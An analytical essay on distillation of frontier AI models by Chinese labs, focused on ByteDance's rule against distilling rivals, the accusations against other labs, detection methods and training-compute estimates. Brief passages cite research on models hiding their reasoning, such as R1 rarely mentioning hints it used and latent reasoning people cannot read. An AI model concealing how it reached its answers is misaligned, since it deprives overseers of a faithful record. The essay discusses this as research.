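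The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further on 8 September in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name), repeated the claim about Fable and K3, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They did not name ByteDance, whose absence from Anthropic's earlier accusations Stan had noted. Two days later, Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic now counted seven labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi.

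"Core" is a strong word for data on this scale, given how much training has to follow it. The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only at the end of September 2025.

### The replies, and the two-week problem

Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June letter. Later that month, according to 胡说成理, it told the media that it respects intellectual property law and does not train its models on the outputs of proprietary AI models. This denial does not cover learning from other companies' open-weight models. It contradicts Anthropic's account, and neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider tell which is right.

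DeepSeek's only public denial came in an exchange with reviewers for the journal *Nature*. The company said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected might contain text written by GPT-4. The other accused companies had not officially replied by mid-August. China's Commerce Ministry answered on behalf of the industry. It rejected the accusation outright but argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States, according to a summary accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These two positions are consistent only if the ministry was referring to different kinds of distillation.

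A model's claims about its own identity are weak evidence of deliberate copying. Lambert attributes Chinese models' calling themselves Claude to fine-tuning on Claude's text. But in May 2026, according to 胡说成理, developers found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 would call itself Qwen or DeepSeek when they asked in Chinese. The usual explanation was that Anthropic had accidentally picked up AI-written text from the Chinese web. Chinese labs could pick up Claude's text the same way.

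Fable 5 became publicly available on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Both Lambert and Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, which funds computer science research, said publicly that this was too little time to distil Fable 5 into K3. The gap may have been slightly longer, since Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) dates Fable 5's first arrival to June. 胡说成理 also cites a White House insider who conceded to the press that the accusation about K3 fundamentally did not make sense.

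At the rate Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, about 650,000 exchanges a day, a lab could collect a million answers in under two days. Using them is harder. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes near the start of post-training, so a lab that added them in early July would have had to repeat much of the reinforcement learning that normally follows, on a model of K3's size, within days. Moonshot could have added some Fable text in a late round of training, and even that would fit Kratsios's wording that Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3. But it could hardly have produced most of K3's ability that way.

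Some evidence suggests that someone distilled Fable or a model of similar strength. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, identifies only one case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a distillation case. That makes access plausible, but it doesn't solve the problem of time. The earlier allegations about Moonshot, which concern older Claude models and months of activity, are much easier to believe as an influence on K3 than the White House's allegation.

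### What a lab gives up by abstaining

Researchers told the Chinese business site 36Kr that a lab refusing to distil starts more slowly in coding and in agent tasks, where a model uses software tools over many steps. It then attracts fewer users for this work and collects less feedback to improve its models.

Reinforcement learning starts slowly when a model rarely succeeds, because training can only reinforce successful attempts. Suppose a lab lets its model try each problem 16 times. If the model solves such problems once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once, so nearly all the computing power is wasted. If training on borrowed solutions first raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%. The problem is worst for agent tasks because a single mistake in a long chain of steps can spoil the whole attempt.

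A lab can get past this point without a rival's help. It can pay programmers to write demonstrations, begin with easier problems, or run a very large number of attempts and fine-tune on the few that succeed. All of these take money or time. A stronger base model requires less of both because it succeeds more often before any of this training begins, so a lab that has ruled out distillation has an additional reason to want a very large model.

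The loss of feedback is harder to assess in ByteDance's case. Doubao's large audience gives the company plenty of data on ordinary conversation, but requests for recipes don't show whether a model can repair a large program. Developers provide that feedback when they accept a change, reject it or report that it broke something else, and a company with a mediocre coding model will get less of it.

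ByteDance was behind in this area. In late July 2026, its Seed-2.1 Pro model ranked 16th on Code Arena WebDev, a leaderboard where people compare web pages and applications that two models built from the same request and vote for the better one. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported that K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by Arena, which runs the leaderboard. No newer major version of Seed was out by early December, so its ranking is more likely to have fallen since July than risen.

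It is unclear how much of that deficit comes from refusing to distil. K3 is very large, and Moonshot may have had a better training recipe or put more of its effort into coding. The volume of alleged copying is also a poor guide to the results. Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, but Moonshot's model overtook the American leaders in July.

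## Why does ByteDance say it will not distil, and do the reasons hold?

Until December 2026, ByteDance's leaders had defended the no-distillation rule only with brief remarks about patience and long-term goals. On 3 December, Seed's Zhu Wenjia gave a technical defence in a talk at the scholarship ceremony. Seed published the text the next day, and 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次披露AGI路线* (2026) reproduces it in full.

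Zhu conceded that distillation is the easiest choice for a lab that wants a strong model within a few months. Seed had discussed it and decided against it. He said AI is still at such an early stage that a lab taking shortcuts now would struggle to get near the upper limit of what models can do. He predicted that there will be less and less worth copying, because models will do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read. He also argued that a lab using distilled data cannot tell whether its own research is working, so its team cannot build up a method.

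### Reasoning that people cannot read

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that the model's layers transform in turn. After the last layer, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and continues. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that is redundant, but a model that reasons in words still discards a lot. A model that reasons in "latent space" passes the vectors along instead. Zhu expects more of this, and expects the remaining reasoning text to become somewhat odd and less useful for training.

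Seed is working on such models itself. In 2025 it released Ouro, four small open models that run each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters or text. Late that year it developed Recycler, which reuses a token's internal vector so that less information is lost in turning it into words. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an architecture similar to Ouro's.

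Research outside ByteDance gives the prediction some support. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to feed its vectors back to itself instead of writing out each step. It scored 97% on a test of logical planning, against 77.5% with written reasoning, but did worse on school mathematics, with 34% against 43%. Written reasoning can also turn strange without a change of architecture. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in ways that were hard to interpret.

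But strange or incomplete reasoning can still be good training data. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When DeepSeek's R1 used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 39% of the time. R1's written reasoning was a poor record of how it reached its answers, yet a Qwen model fine-tuned on that kind of text improved greatly.

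Final answers would also remain available, and a lab can check many of them by running the code or comparing the result with a known solution. In agent tasks, it can also copy the agent's commands, its file edits and the results it reads. The model can't keep its commands and edits in latent space because it has to send them to tools, which are often part of the customer's own software. Losing the written reasoning would therefore matter most in mathematics and science, where a short answer may depend on pages of working, and less in coding and agent tasks, where Seed most needs help.

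Latent reasoning would take little away from a lab distilling a closed model, because most of the model's reasoning is already hidden. With an open-weight model, the lab can read even the internal vectors. *FitNets*, a 2014 paper by Adriana Romero and colleagues, showed that small image classifiers could be trained to match a teacher's internal layers. Doing this with a model the size of Kimi K3 would be much harder, but latent reasoning would not prevent it.

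If distillation is going to lose its value, a lab has a reason to use it now, while it still works. The prediction is a reason not to distil today only if a team that starts will find it hard to stop, and that claim depends on Zhu's other arguments.

### Whether distilled data hides the quality of pre-training

Zhu considered this the more important problem. He said that if a lab adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, the model quickly gets much better, and nobody can still tell how good the pre-training was. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

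| Stage | Recipe A | Recipe B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| After adding distilled data | 80 | 81 | 1 |

Recipe B is much better, but a team that looked only at the finished models would barely notice the difference. If A were cheaper, the team might choose it and build its next generation of models on the weaker recipe.

The gap shrinks because both models are moving toward the same teacher. Suppose distillation closes a fraction $k$ of the distance between a model's score $s$ and the teacher's score $T$:

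$$s' = s + k(T - s)$$

Here $s'$ is the score afterward. For two recipes, the gap is then

$$s'_B - s'_A = (1-k)(s_B - s_A)$$

The invented scores fit a teacher score of 83.3 and $k = 0.9$, so distillation hides nine-tenths of the gap. More effective distillation would hide more of it.

Random error makes this worse. On a 500-question test, assuming the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 3.1 points before distillation and 2.5 after. The team could detect a ten-point gap but could not distinguish a one-point gap from chance. It would need about 12,500 questions for a one-point gap after distillation to reach two standard errors.

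A lab can avoid this problem by testing both models before adding the distilled data, as labs routinely do. Seed already tracks pre-training loss, which it can measure without post-training, so a careful team could use distillation and still judge how well its pre-training worked.

Early tests don't always show which recipe is better, though. A base model usually can't carry out a long agent task, so two recipes may both score near zero on the ability the lab cares about most. Loss per token isn't directly comparable if the recipes divide text into tokens differently. And two base models with similar losses may respond differently to reinforcement learning. To find out, a lab has to post-train both without distilled data, in a separate branch from the model it plans to release.

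That takes computing power and staff time, but a lab can do much of it on smaller models. ByteDance has already done something similar. 胡说成理 recalls that in 2025 the company released two base versions of Seed-OSS, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without, because such data might interfere with later research.

I think Zhu has described a real temptation rather than a technical impossibility.

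A team under pressure to release will be inclined to drop the clean branch once the distilled one scores well. ByteDance could have dealt with that by requiring clean tests instead of banning distillation.

The three trillion tokens in Zhu's example would take 1.5 billion exchanges at 2,000 tokens each, about 52 times the number Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. A lab could hardly collect that much from Claude unnoticed, but it could generate it with an open-weight model on its own servers. The example therefore fits open distillation of a model like K3 better than secret use of an American one. Smaller amounts can cause the same trouble, as the Qwen model's improvement showed.

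### What a team learns from someone else's answers

According to Deng and Zhang's account of the talk, a team using distilled data does not know how that data was made, and so loses the chance to explore the technique. This point is missing from the published text, where the reason given is that the team can't tell what caused an improvement and so fails to build up a method. Zhu may have said the extra words and Seed may have cut them, or the reporters may have added them as an explanation. Either way, the point should be assessed separately, because better evaluation wouldn't show the team how the data was made.

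A finished solution does not show which problems the teacher's developers chose, how they scored attempts, or which approaches they tried and abandoned. A lab that wants to overtake the teacher eventually has to work this out itself, and if it has bought or copied the results for several model generations, it may have nobody who knows how.

Distilling well also takes skill, however. Much of what the OpenThoughts team learned about choosing questions and filtering answers would also help a lab make data with its own models. If the American accusations against DeepSeek are right, distillation did not stop it from doing original work on architecture. In late 2024 ByteDance proposed Hyper-Connections, which replaces the single stream of information between a model's layers with several parallel ones. Zhu acknowledged in the talk that DeepSeek developed this design into a variant called mHC and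 used it in V4.

The argument is weakest against limited uses, which are what Seed's researchers reportedly proposed. 胡说成理 describes three formal debates inside Seed, while warning that the account comes from a single outlet and that outsiders can't check it:

- In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, some researchers wanted to use the outputs of American closed models to repair specific weaknesses in reasoning. Seed's own pre-training would have stayed as it was.
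- In late 2025, American labs were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese labs could not buy. Researchers proposed making up for the missing computing power with data, on the grounds that a rival's finished reasoning is the product of computing the rival has already paid for.
- In July 2026, after K3 came out, the proposal was to distil only open-weight models.

None of the three won the support of top management. A lab could use borrowed examples just to start reinforcement learning. It would still have to build its own practice tasks and scoring, and it could replace the borrowed examples with its own model's outputs in the next generation. Zhu did not explain why Seed couldn't do this.

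He may think that a team rarely gives up a shortcut once it has one. That is plausible, but whether the shortcut is worth taking depends on how much it slows later progress. Suppose distillation puts a lab six months ahead and then slows its progress by 10%, because its researchers learn less. The lab would keep its lead for 60 months, or for 20 months if the slowdown were 30%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a measurement of the real slowdown. Zhu remarked in the same talk that AI had gone from gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad to solving Millennium Prize problems in little more than a year, and at that pace even 20 months is a long time to be behind.

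### Jensen Huang's defence of studying rivals

Republika's *AS Ancam Sanksi China, Bos Nvidia Justru Pasang Badan soal Distilasi AI* (2026) reported at the end of September that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had defended distillation against American threats of sanctions, on the principle that companies are entitled to test and study their competitors' products. He had already pushed back in July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over "IP theft", according to Stanciuc's *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (2026).

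Huang and Zhu could both be right, because Huang is talking about what companies are allowed to do and Zhu about what is good for a lab. Zhu never called distillation theft. He also didn't mention rivals' terms of service, although Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

A lab that collects a closed model's answers sees what the model can do, which is closer to test-driving a competitor's car than to taking it apart. Reading K3's published design and inspecting its parameters is more like taking the car apart to see how its parts fit together, and nothing reported about ByteDance's rule forbids that.

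Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang called open models like Kimi "excellent" and said they could increase demand for chips and data centres. *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that cheaper models could leave more of the industry's revenue for hardware. Huang also argued that open-weight models are essential to adopting AI safely and securely. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether distilling makes a lab worse at research.

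### Sanctions and TikTok

When Zhang Yiming's remarks were reported in August, almost everyone in the Chinese industry attributed them to concern about TikTok, according to 胡说成理. None of the other Chinese AI companies in the dispute has an overseas business on that scale, so ByteDance has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. The Information's analysis was similar. In December 2025, ByteDance signed a deal to cut its stake in TikTok's US operation to just under 20%, so Washington has less to threaten, but ByteDance still has a stake to protect. Sanctions could also hurt Seed directly by restricting its access to American technology.

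ByteDance's rule against distillation dates from 2023, so the accusations of 2026 can't have produced it. They may have made it harder to abandon, and Zhang did speak at Seed's meeting about a day after the White House accused Moonshot. Fear for TikTok could be an older motive, since the US government first tried to force its sale in 2020.

At a company-wide meeting on 6 August, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, denied that outside pressure lay behind the company's insistence on developing its own models. *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会* (李, 2026) quotes him as calling such reports a wild guess. Liang said the real reason was that the company wanted the team to delay gratification and build strong technical foundations, which he considered crucial to reaching artificial general intelligence in the long run. He told staff to accept being behind for a while.

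Liang's denial is clear, but it is weak evidence. He would have had good reason to make it even if it were false, because a Chinese company gains nothing at home by admitting that the US government influences its research. He was speaking to tens of thousands of employees, and the press had his remarks by that afternoon. He also denied only that pressure was the reason, so it could still be one of several. Zhang, Liang and Zhu have all given much the same explanation, but they speak for the same company, so their agreement adds little.

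胡说成理 offers a better argument against the TikTok explanation, which is that the ban also covers Chinese open-weight models. A lab can run these on its own servers without any American company noticing, so the essay argues that ByteDance would have no reason to ban distilling them if it feared only American regulators.

But if ByteDance had trained on K3, American officials who believed that Moonshot had distilled Fable could have said that ByteDance was acquiring Fable's abilities indirectly. Several other Chinese labs accused of distillation also publish open-weight models, so a cautious lawyer might well have recommended a ban on training on any of them. A total ban is also easier to enforce than one that requires staff to trace where each model's training data came from.

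The breadth of the rule is still some evidence of technical motives. Suppose a company with purely technical motives would write so broad a rule 80% of the time, and a company worried only about Washington would do so 40% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the technical one at about two in three. Both percentages are guesses, meant only to show roughly how strong the evidence is. Pressure may still have played a part.

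### Reputation and the founder's judgment

Some Chinese commentators dismissed Zhang's stand as image-building, and the rule does have publicity value. ByteDance was not on the growing list of companies accused of distilling, and "we don't copy" is a flattering explanation for being behind. Concern for reputation could even explain the ban on Chinese models, since depending on a start-up like Moonshot would embarrass a company of ByteDance's size.

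But this doesn't fully explain the rule, because ByteDance kept it for about three years without advertising it. According to 杨's summary of The Information's report, employees consider the refusal one of the reasons ByteDance's language models have fallen behind those of other Chinese labs. A company mainly interested in its image would probably have publicized the policy earlier or broken it quietly, though whether ByteDance did break it is a separate question.

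Zhang's own convictions fit the evidence better. 银杏科技's *这一次，张一鸣为何亲自发声？* (2026) reports that he named delayed gratification as his foremost trait in a 2016 interview, and he used the same phrase to Seed's staff a decade later. The article attributes earlier decisions to the same habit, such as putting the news app Toutiao's profits into its recommendation algorithm. 胡说成理 calls the ban the first major technical judgment from Zhang's nearly two years of intensive study of AI. That overstates it, since Zhang was upholding an old rule, though he did so when the case for dropping it was strongest.

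A founder's belief in patience explains why the rule survived, but it isn't evidence that the rule is wise, because it could justify almost any delay. Zhu did acknowledge that ByteDance was not fully confident of reaching the world's top level, and that if it fell behind while developing everything itself, it could end up in a very weak position or suffer serious harm.

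## Has ByteDance kept to its own rule?

ByteDance has admitted that its early training data contained material generated by OpenAI's GPT models, and says it removed that material around mid-2023. Nobody appears to have published evidence of a breach since then. But most of what is known about ByteDance's conduct comes from the company or people close to it, and outsiders have no reliable way to test a closed model for copying.

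### GPT data in Project Seed

The fullest account of the rule's origin comes from Luo Yihang, a technology journalist who reported it on the Chinese site 硅星人 in August 2026. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarizes his report in English. In 2023, some ByteDance engineers used text from OpenAI's API in research on a small model. That April, the company introduced checks on how its staff used the API, and the model team then banned GPT-generated material from training data. Later, ByteDance sampled its own models' answers and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to find out whether the people it paid to label and write training examples had secretly used GPT to do it.

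In December 2023, Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* reported that the company said it had put safeguards in place that April, so ByteDance did not invent the April date in 2026 to look good.

ByteDance was then defending itself against The Verge, an American technology site whose editor Alex Heath had obtained internal documents about Project Seed, ByteDance's effort to build a large language model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*, Heath found that ByteDance had used OpenAI's API at nearly every stage of the project, including training and evaluation, and that employees had discussed hiding the evidence through "data desensitization". 胡说成理 recalls that Heath's source inside the company said its talk of keeping everything legal was really about not getting caught. OpenAI, whose terms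 forbade this use of its API, suspended ByteDance's account the same day.

ByteDance conceded part of this. TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023) reports that ByteDance said it had used GPT-generated data to "annotate the model" and had removed the data around mid-2023. "Annotate" could mean having GPT sort documents by topic or quality, or having it write example answers for a model to imitate, which is distillation. In either case, GPT's output was in the training data for a while, perhaps for a couple of months after the April rule. Cleaning up a large dataset takes time, so the delay isn't necessarily a breach.

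The Verge's report, though unfavorable to ByteDance, also supports the company on one point. Heath wrote that ByteDance had told the team months earlier to stop using GPT-generated text in developing its models. But Heath also reported that staff were still using the API to evaluate Doubao. Published accounts of the rule don't make clear whether it allows evaluation with a rival's model.

It is also unclear how much ByteDance used OpenAI's API. ByteDance said it had used the API "to a very limited extent", according to AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models*, and an OpenAI spokesperson called the use minimal. Heath reported that ByteDance regularly hit its usage limits. These statements may be compatible, because most of ByteDance's access ran through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenAI's spokesperson may have counted only direct traffic. OpenAI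 promised a full investigation but never published its findings.

### Three proposals to make an exception

As Luo describes it, the 2023 rule covered only GPT. An explicit ban on distilling open-weight models came only after the July 2026 meeting. It is unclear whether a Seed researcher would have broken any written rule by training a model on DeepSeek R1's answers in 2025. But Seed's researchers seem to have believed they needed the leadership's permission to use any rival's outputs, because Luo reports that they asked three times without success.

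DeepSeek's R1 prompted the January 2025 proposal to use answers from American closed models. Seed's researchers thought they had as much talent and computing power as DeepSeek, yet their model reasoned less well than R1. Rumours that DeepSeek had used American models' outputs offered an explanation, and some of the researchers asked why ByteDance shouldn't do the same.

The late-2025 proposal was a response to the lack of Blackwell chips. ByteDance had reportedly trained Seedance 2.0 on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and Seed's researchers saw the hardware gap widening. Supporters of distillation argued that a frontier model's outputs would show Seed which approaches worked, so it wouldn't have to use scarce computing power to explore them all. The view that "if all else fails, we should distill" was gaining support inside the lab.

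The July 2026 dispute must have been short, since Seed's all-hands meeting and the release of Kimi K3 were only about a week apart. Moonshot had fewer people and less money than Seed, but Kimi K3 was much stronger than Seed's model. Researchers first proposed collecting frontier models' reasoning, code and examples of tool use on a large scale. After others raised the legal and political risks, a compromise emerged: Seed would distil only open-weight models, on its own servers. Zhang Yiming rejected it. According to Luo, Zhang had told Seed several times, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill."

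Luo names Zhang only as the person who rejected the July compromise. 胡说成理 guesses that Zhang also blocked the January 2025 proposal, since he was already sitting in on Seed's technical reviews.

The accounts of all three debates come from this one report and its anonymous sources. Those sources also said that TikTok's future carried "almost zero" weight in the decision, which is very close to what ByteDance's chief executive said in public, so some of them may have wanted to help the company. The Information partly supports the report. According to 杨's summary, its sources described a recurring argument that fits the debates after R1 and K3 well. The Information doesn't confirm the number of debates, the details of the proposals or the debate about Blackwell chips.

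If Luo's account is right, it is modest evidence that ByteDance kept to the rule, because researchers who were already distilling rivals' models on a large scale with their managers' approval would not have needed to keep asking for permission. It is weaker evidence that small teams or individuals kept to it, since they had a strong motive to distill those models and could have done so without telling anyone.

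### Checks after the July meeting

ByteDance seems to have worried about this. Luo reports that after the meeting, Seed adopted an explicit policy against distilling open-weight models, including K3. Luo is the only source for the claim that the ban names K3. According to 胡说成理, the API checks that came with the policy covered past use, which would mean that ByteDance was looking for violations that might already have happened.

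If the logs showed bulk requests to an outside model, investigators could look for that model's answers in Seed's training files. Users also share large collections of other models' answers on public sites, and a dataset downloaded from one of these would be much harder to trace. ByteDance has not said whether it found anything. A report that the company had disciplined someone would make the rule more credible, since it would show that the checks worked.

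### ByteDance's absence from the accusations

As Stan noted, Anthropic had not named ByteDance among the companies it accused of distillation by early August. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI did not name it either, although the agencies were looking at the distillation of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed campaigns to seven labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them, none of which is ByteDance, and does not name the other two. But two days after Anthropic's report, a commentary on the Chinese site 虎嗅, 野生编辑部's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), still treated ByteDance as the exception among Chinese labs, which suggests that Anthropic had not accused it.

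This absence is some evidence that ByteDance has kept to its rule, because Anthropic has detected fairly small campaigns. It attributed about 400,000 exchanges to Xiaomi and, in February, only 150,000 to DeepSeek. A typical set of a million prompts would be nearly seven times the DeepSeek figure. If ByteDance had collected a set that size directly from Claude, Anthropic would have had a reasonable chance of noticing.

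However, it is harder to attribute a campaign than to notice one. Anthropic names a lab only when it has high confidence. It found that a pool of accounts used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It also says some labs buy transcripts of Claude's conversations from resellers. In those deals, the buyer sends Anthropic no requests. And if ByteDance ran K3 or Qwen on its own servers and trained on the outputs, no American company could see it.

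### Testing the models themselves

Outsiders can't see the training data, so they have to look in a model's output for signs that it learned from another model. The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Kun Li et al., 2024) tested 27 language models and found that 7 of them, or 26%, sometimes misidentified themselves. After comparing the models' outputs, it concluded that the mistakes came from hallucination rather than copying. A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model wasn't copied, because a developer can teach a model its own name with a few examples.

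Writing style is more informative. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The paper also fine-tuned two base models, one from Meta and one from Google, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart only about 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, compared with about 96% for the companies' own versions. Fine-tuning on another model's text can therefore strongly affect how a model writes.

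A lab can also remove the teacher model's stylistic fingerprint, on purpose or by accident. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), the detection company Copyleaks attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI. The same method failed to match 99.3% of the texts by Microsoft's Phi-4 to any of the model families it covered, including OpenAI's, even though Microsoft had openly trained Phi-4 on large amounts of synthetic data with a GPT-4 model as a teacher. If the method can miss a distilled model, failing to match a ByteDance model to a Western lab would be weak evidence that ByteDance hadn't copied one.

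*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), by Sunbowen Lee and colleagues, included a ByteDance model in its tests. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's answers resembled those of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 |
| Alibaba's Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| ByteDance's Doubao-Pro | 3.72 |
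| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |

Doubao also gave almost no suspicious answers when the researchers tried to trick models into revealing a false identity. The researchers listed Doubao, Claude and Gemini as exceptions to a general pattern of heavy distillation. This is the best outside evidence in ByteDance's favour, and it is consistent with the company's removal of GPT-generated text from its data in 2023.

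This evidence is still limited. Similarity scores depend on the models' ability as well as on whether one was distilled from the other, because two good models will often give the same correct answer in much the same way. The analyst firm IDC (2026) likewise argues, in discussing policy, that similar behaviour does not by itself prove improper extraction. The comparison used GPT-4o as the reference, so it would probably have missed distillation from a model that writes differently. It also tested a Doubao model that predates all three of the debates Luo describes.

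Chatbot text on the web makes every such test harder to interpret. If we assume that 1% of a 50-trillion-token pre-training set is chatbot writing collected incidentally, that is 500 billion tokens, almost nine times the estimated total for the exchanges in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba. Scattered web text should affect a model less than a concentrated set of good answers in post-training. But a lab's model could still pick up some phrases and habits from a rival's model that the lab never queried.

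A watermark would give much firmer evidence. The teacher model's developer uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on the text picks up the same bias. In 10,000 tokens from an unrelated model, about 5,000 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of 50. If the tokens are independent, a count of 5,250 or more, at least five standard deviations above the mean, would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

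In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues detected that a model had been trained on another model's output, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried a watermark. They had access to the trained model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for Doubao. The method also requires the original model's developer to have added the watermark before anyone copied the text, so it can't settle what happened in 2023.

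### The two Seed-OSS base models

The two open-weight base versions of Seed-OSS are also relevant. Each has 36 billion parameters, but ByteDance added synthetic instruction data (model-written examples of requests and answers) to only one of them. VentureBeat (2025) describes that version as the stronger general-purpose option. The scores below are ByteDance's own, in percent.

| Test | With synthetic instruction data | Without |
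|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 81.7 | 61.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 31.7 | 35.2 |

The added synthetic data raised the mathematics score by 20 points and apparently lowered the graduate-level science score slightly. ByteDance clearly knew how much such data could distort a comparison between base models more than a year before Zhu Wenjia argued this publicly. It also paid to train a version without the data and gave that version away.

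ByteDance also offered the synthetic version for general use, so 胡说成理 reads too much into the release in taking it as a sign that ByteDance is wary even of distilling its own models. More importantly, "synthetic" means only that a model wrote the data. ByteDance's own models could have written all of it, which the rule allows, or a rival's model could have written some. The other version may also contain AI-written text, because ByteDance left out only the instruction data it would have added deliberately, not every web page that a chatbot had helped to write.

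Because the parameters are public, outsiders could feed both versions answers written by GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models and measure how much probability each version gives to every token. If the added data made DeepSeek's answers far more predictable but barely changed the figures for the others, a DeepSeek model would be a plausible source of that data. Even then, the data might have come from a ByteDance model that had learned DeepSeek's style from the web. Outsiders can't run this test on Doubao.

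## What does it take to build a model of this size independently?

A lab needs the same chips whether or not it distils other labs' models, and nearly the same amount of text from other sources. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has alleged would have supplied about 0.1% of the tokens for a 50-trillion-token training run. ByteDance's planned model, reportedly of up to 10 trillion parameters, would be a huge project with or without copying. In pre-training, the no-distillation rule mainly limits where ByteDance can get synthetic data.

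### Computation

Developers estimate the arithmetic in a training run with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes substantial in long texts.

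ByteDance has published neither $N$ nor $D$ for the new model, so the inputs here are assumptions. If 300 billion parameters are active for each token and the model trains on 50 trillion tokens, then

$$C = 6 \times (3\times10^{11}) \times (5\times10^{13}) = 9\times10^{25}$$

Suppose ByteDance has 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H200. Together they would perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run in about 87 days, close to the low end of the three to six months that the *Financial Times*' source called typical. With 500 billion active parameters, the same run would take 145 days.

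The H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, has a published peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H200's. Real training runs reach only part of the peak. According to 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026), ByteDance's MegaScale training system, built in 2023, reached more than 55%, at least 1.3 times the figure for mainstream open-source software. The table applies 55% to the H20's peak.

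| Hardware | Assumed speed per chip (operations a second) | Time for 9 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 chips, as in the example | 400 trillion | 87 days |
| 10,000 H200s | 400 trillion | 260 days |
| 30,000 H20s, 16-bit | 81 trillion | 427 days |
| 30,000 H20s, 8-bit | 163 trillion | 213 days |

ByteDance would need about 147,000 H20s to finish the 16-bit run in 87 days. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak speed, but the coarser rounding can make training unstable. 邓 and 张 report that Seed has been working on low-precision training this year. The 55% is probably optimistic for a mixture-of-experts model, because chips lose time sending tokens to experts on other chips.

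The example is close to a figure Anthropic disclosed in December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, discussed how to measure progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A user of the forum LessWrong noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the count includes post-training. A training run of that size looks within ByteDance's reach.

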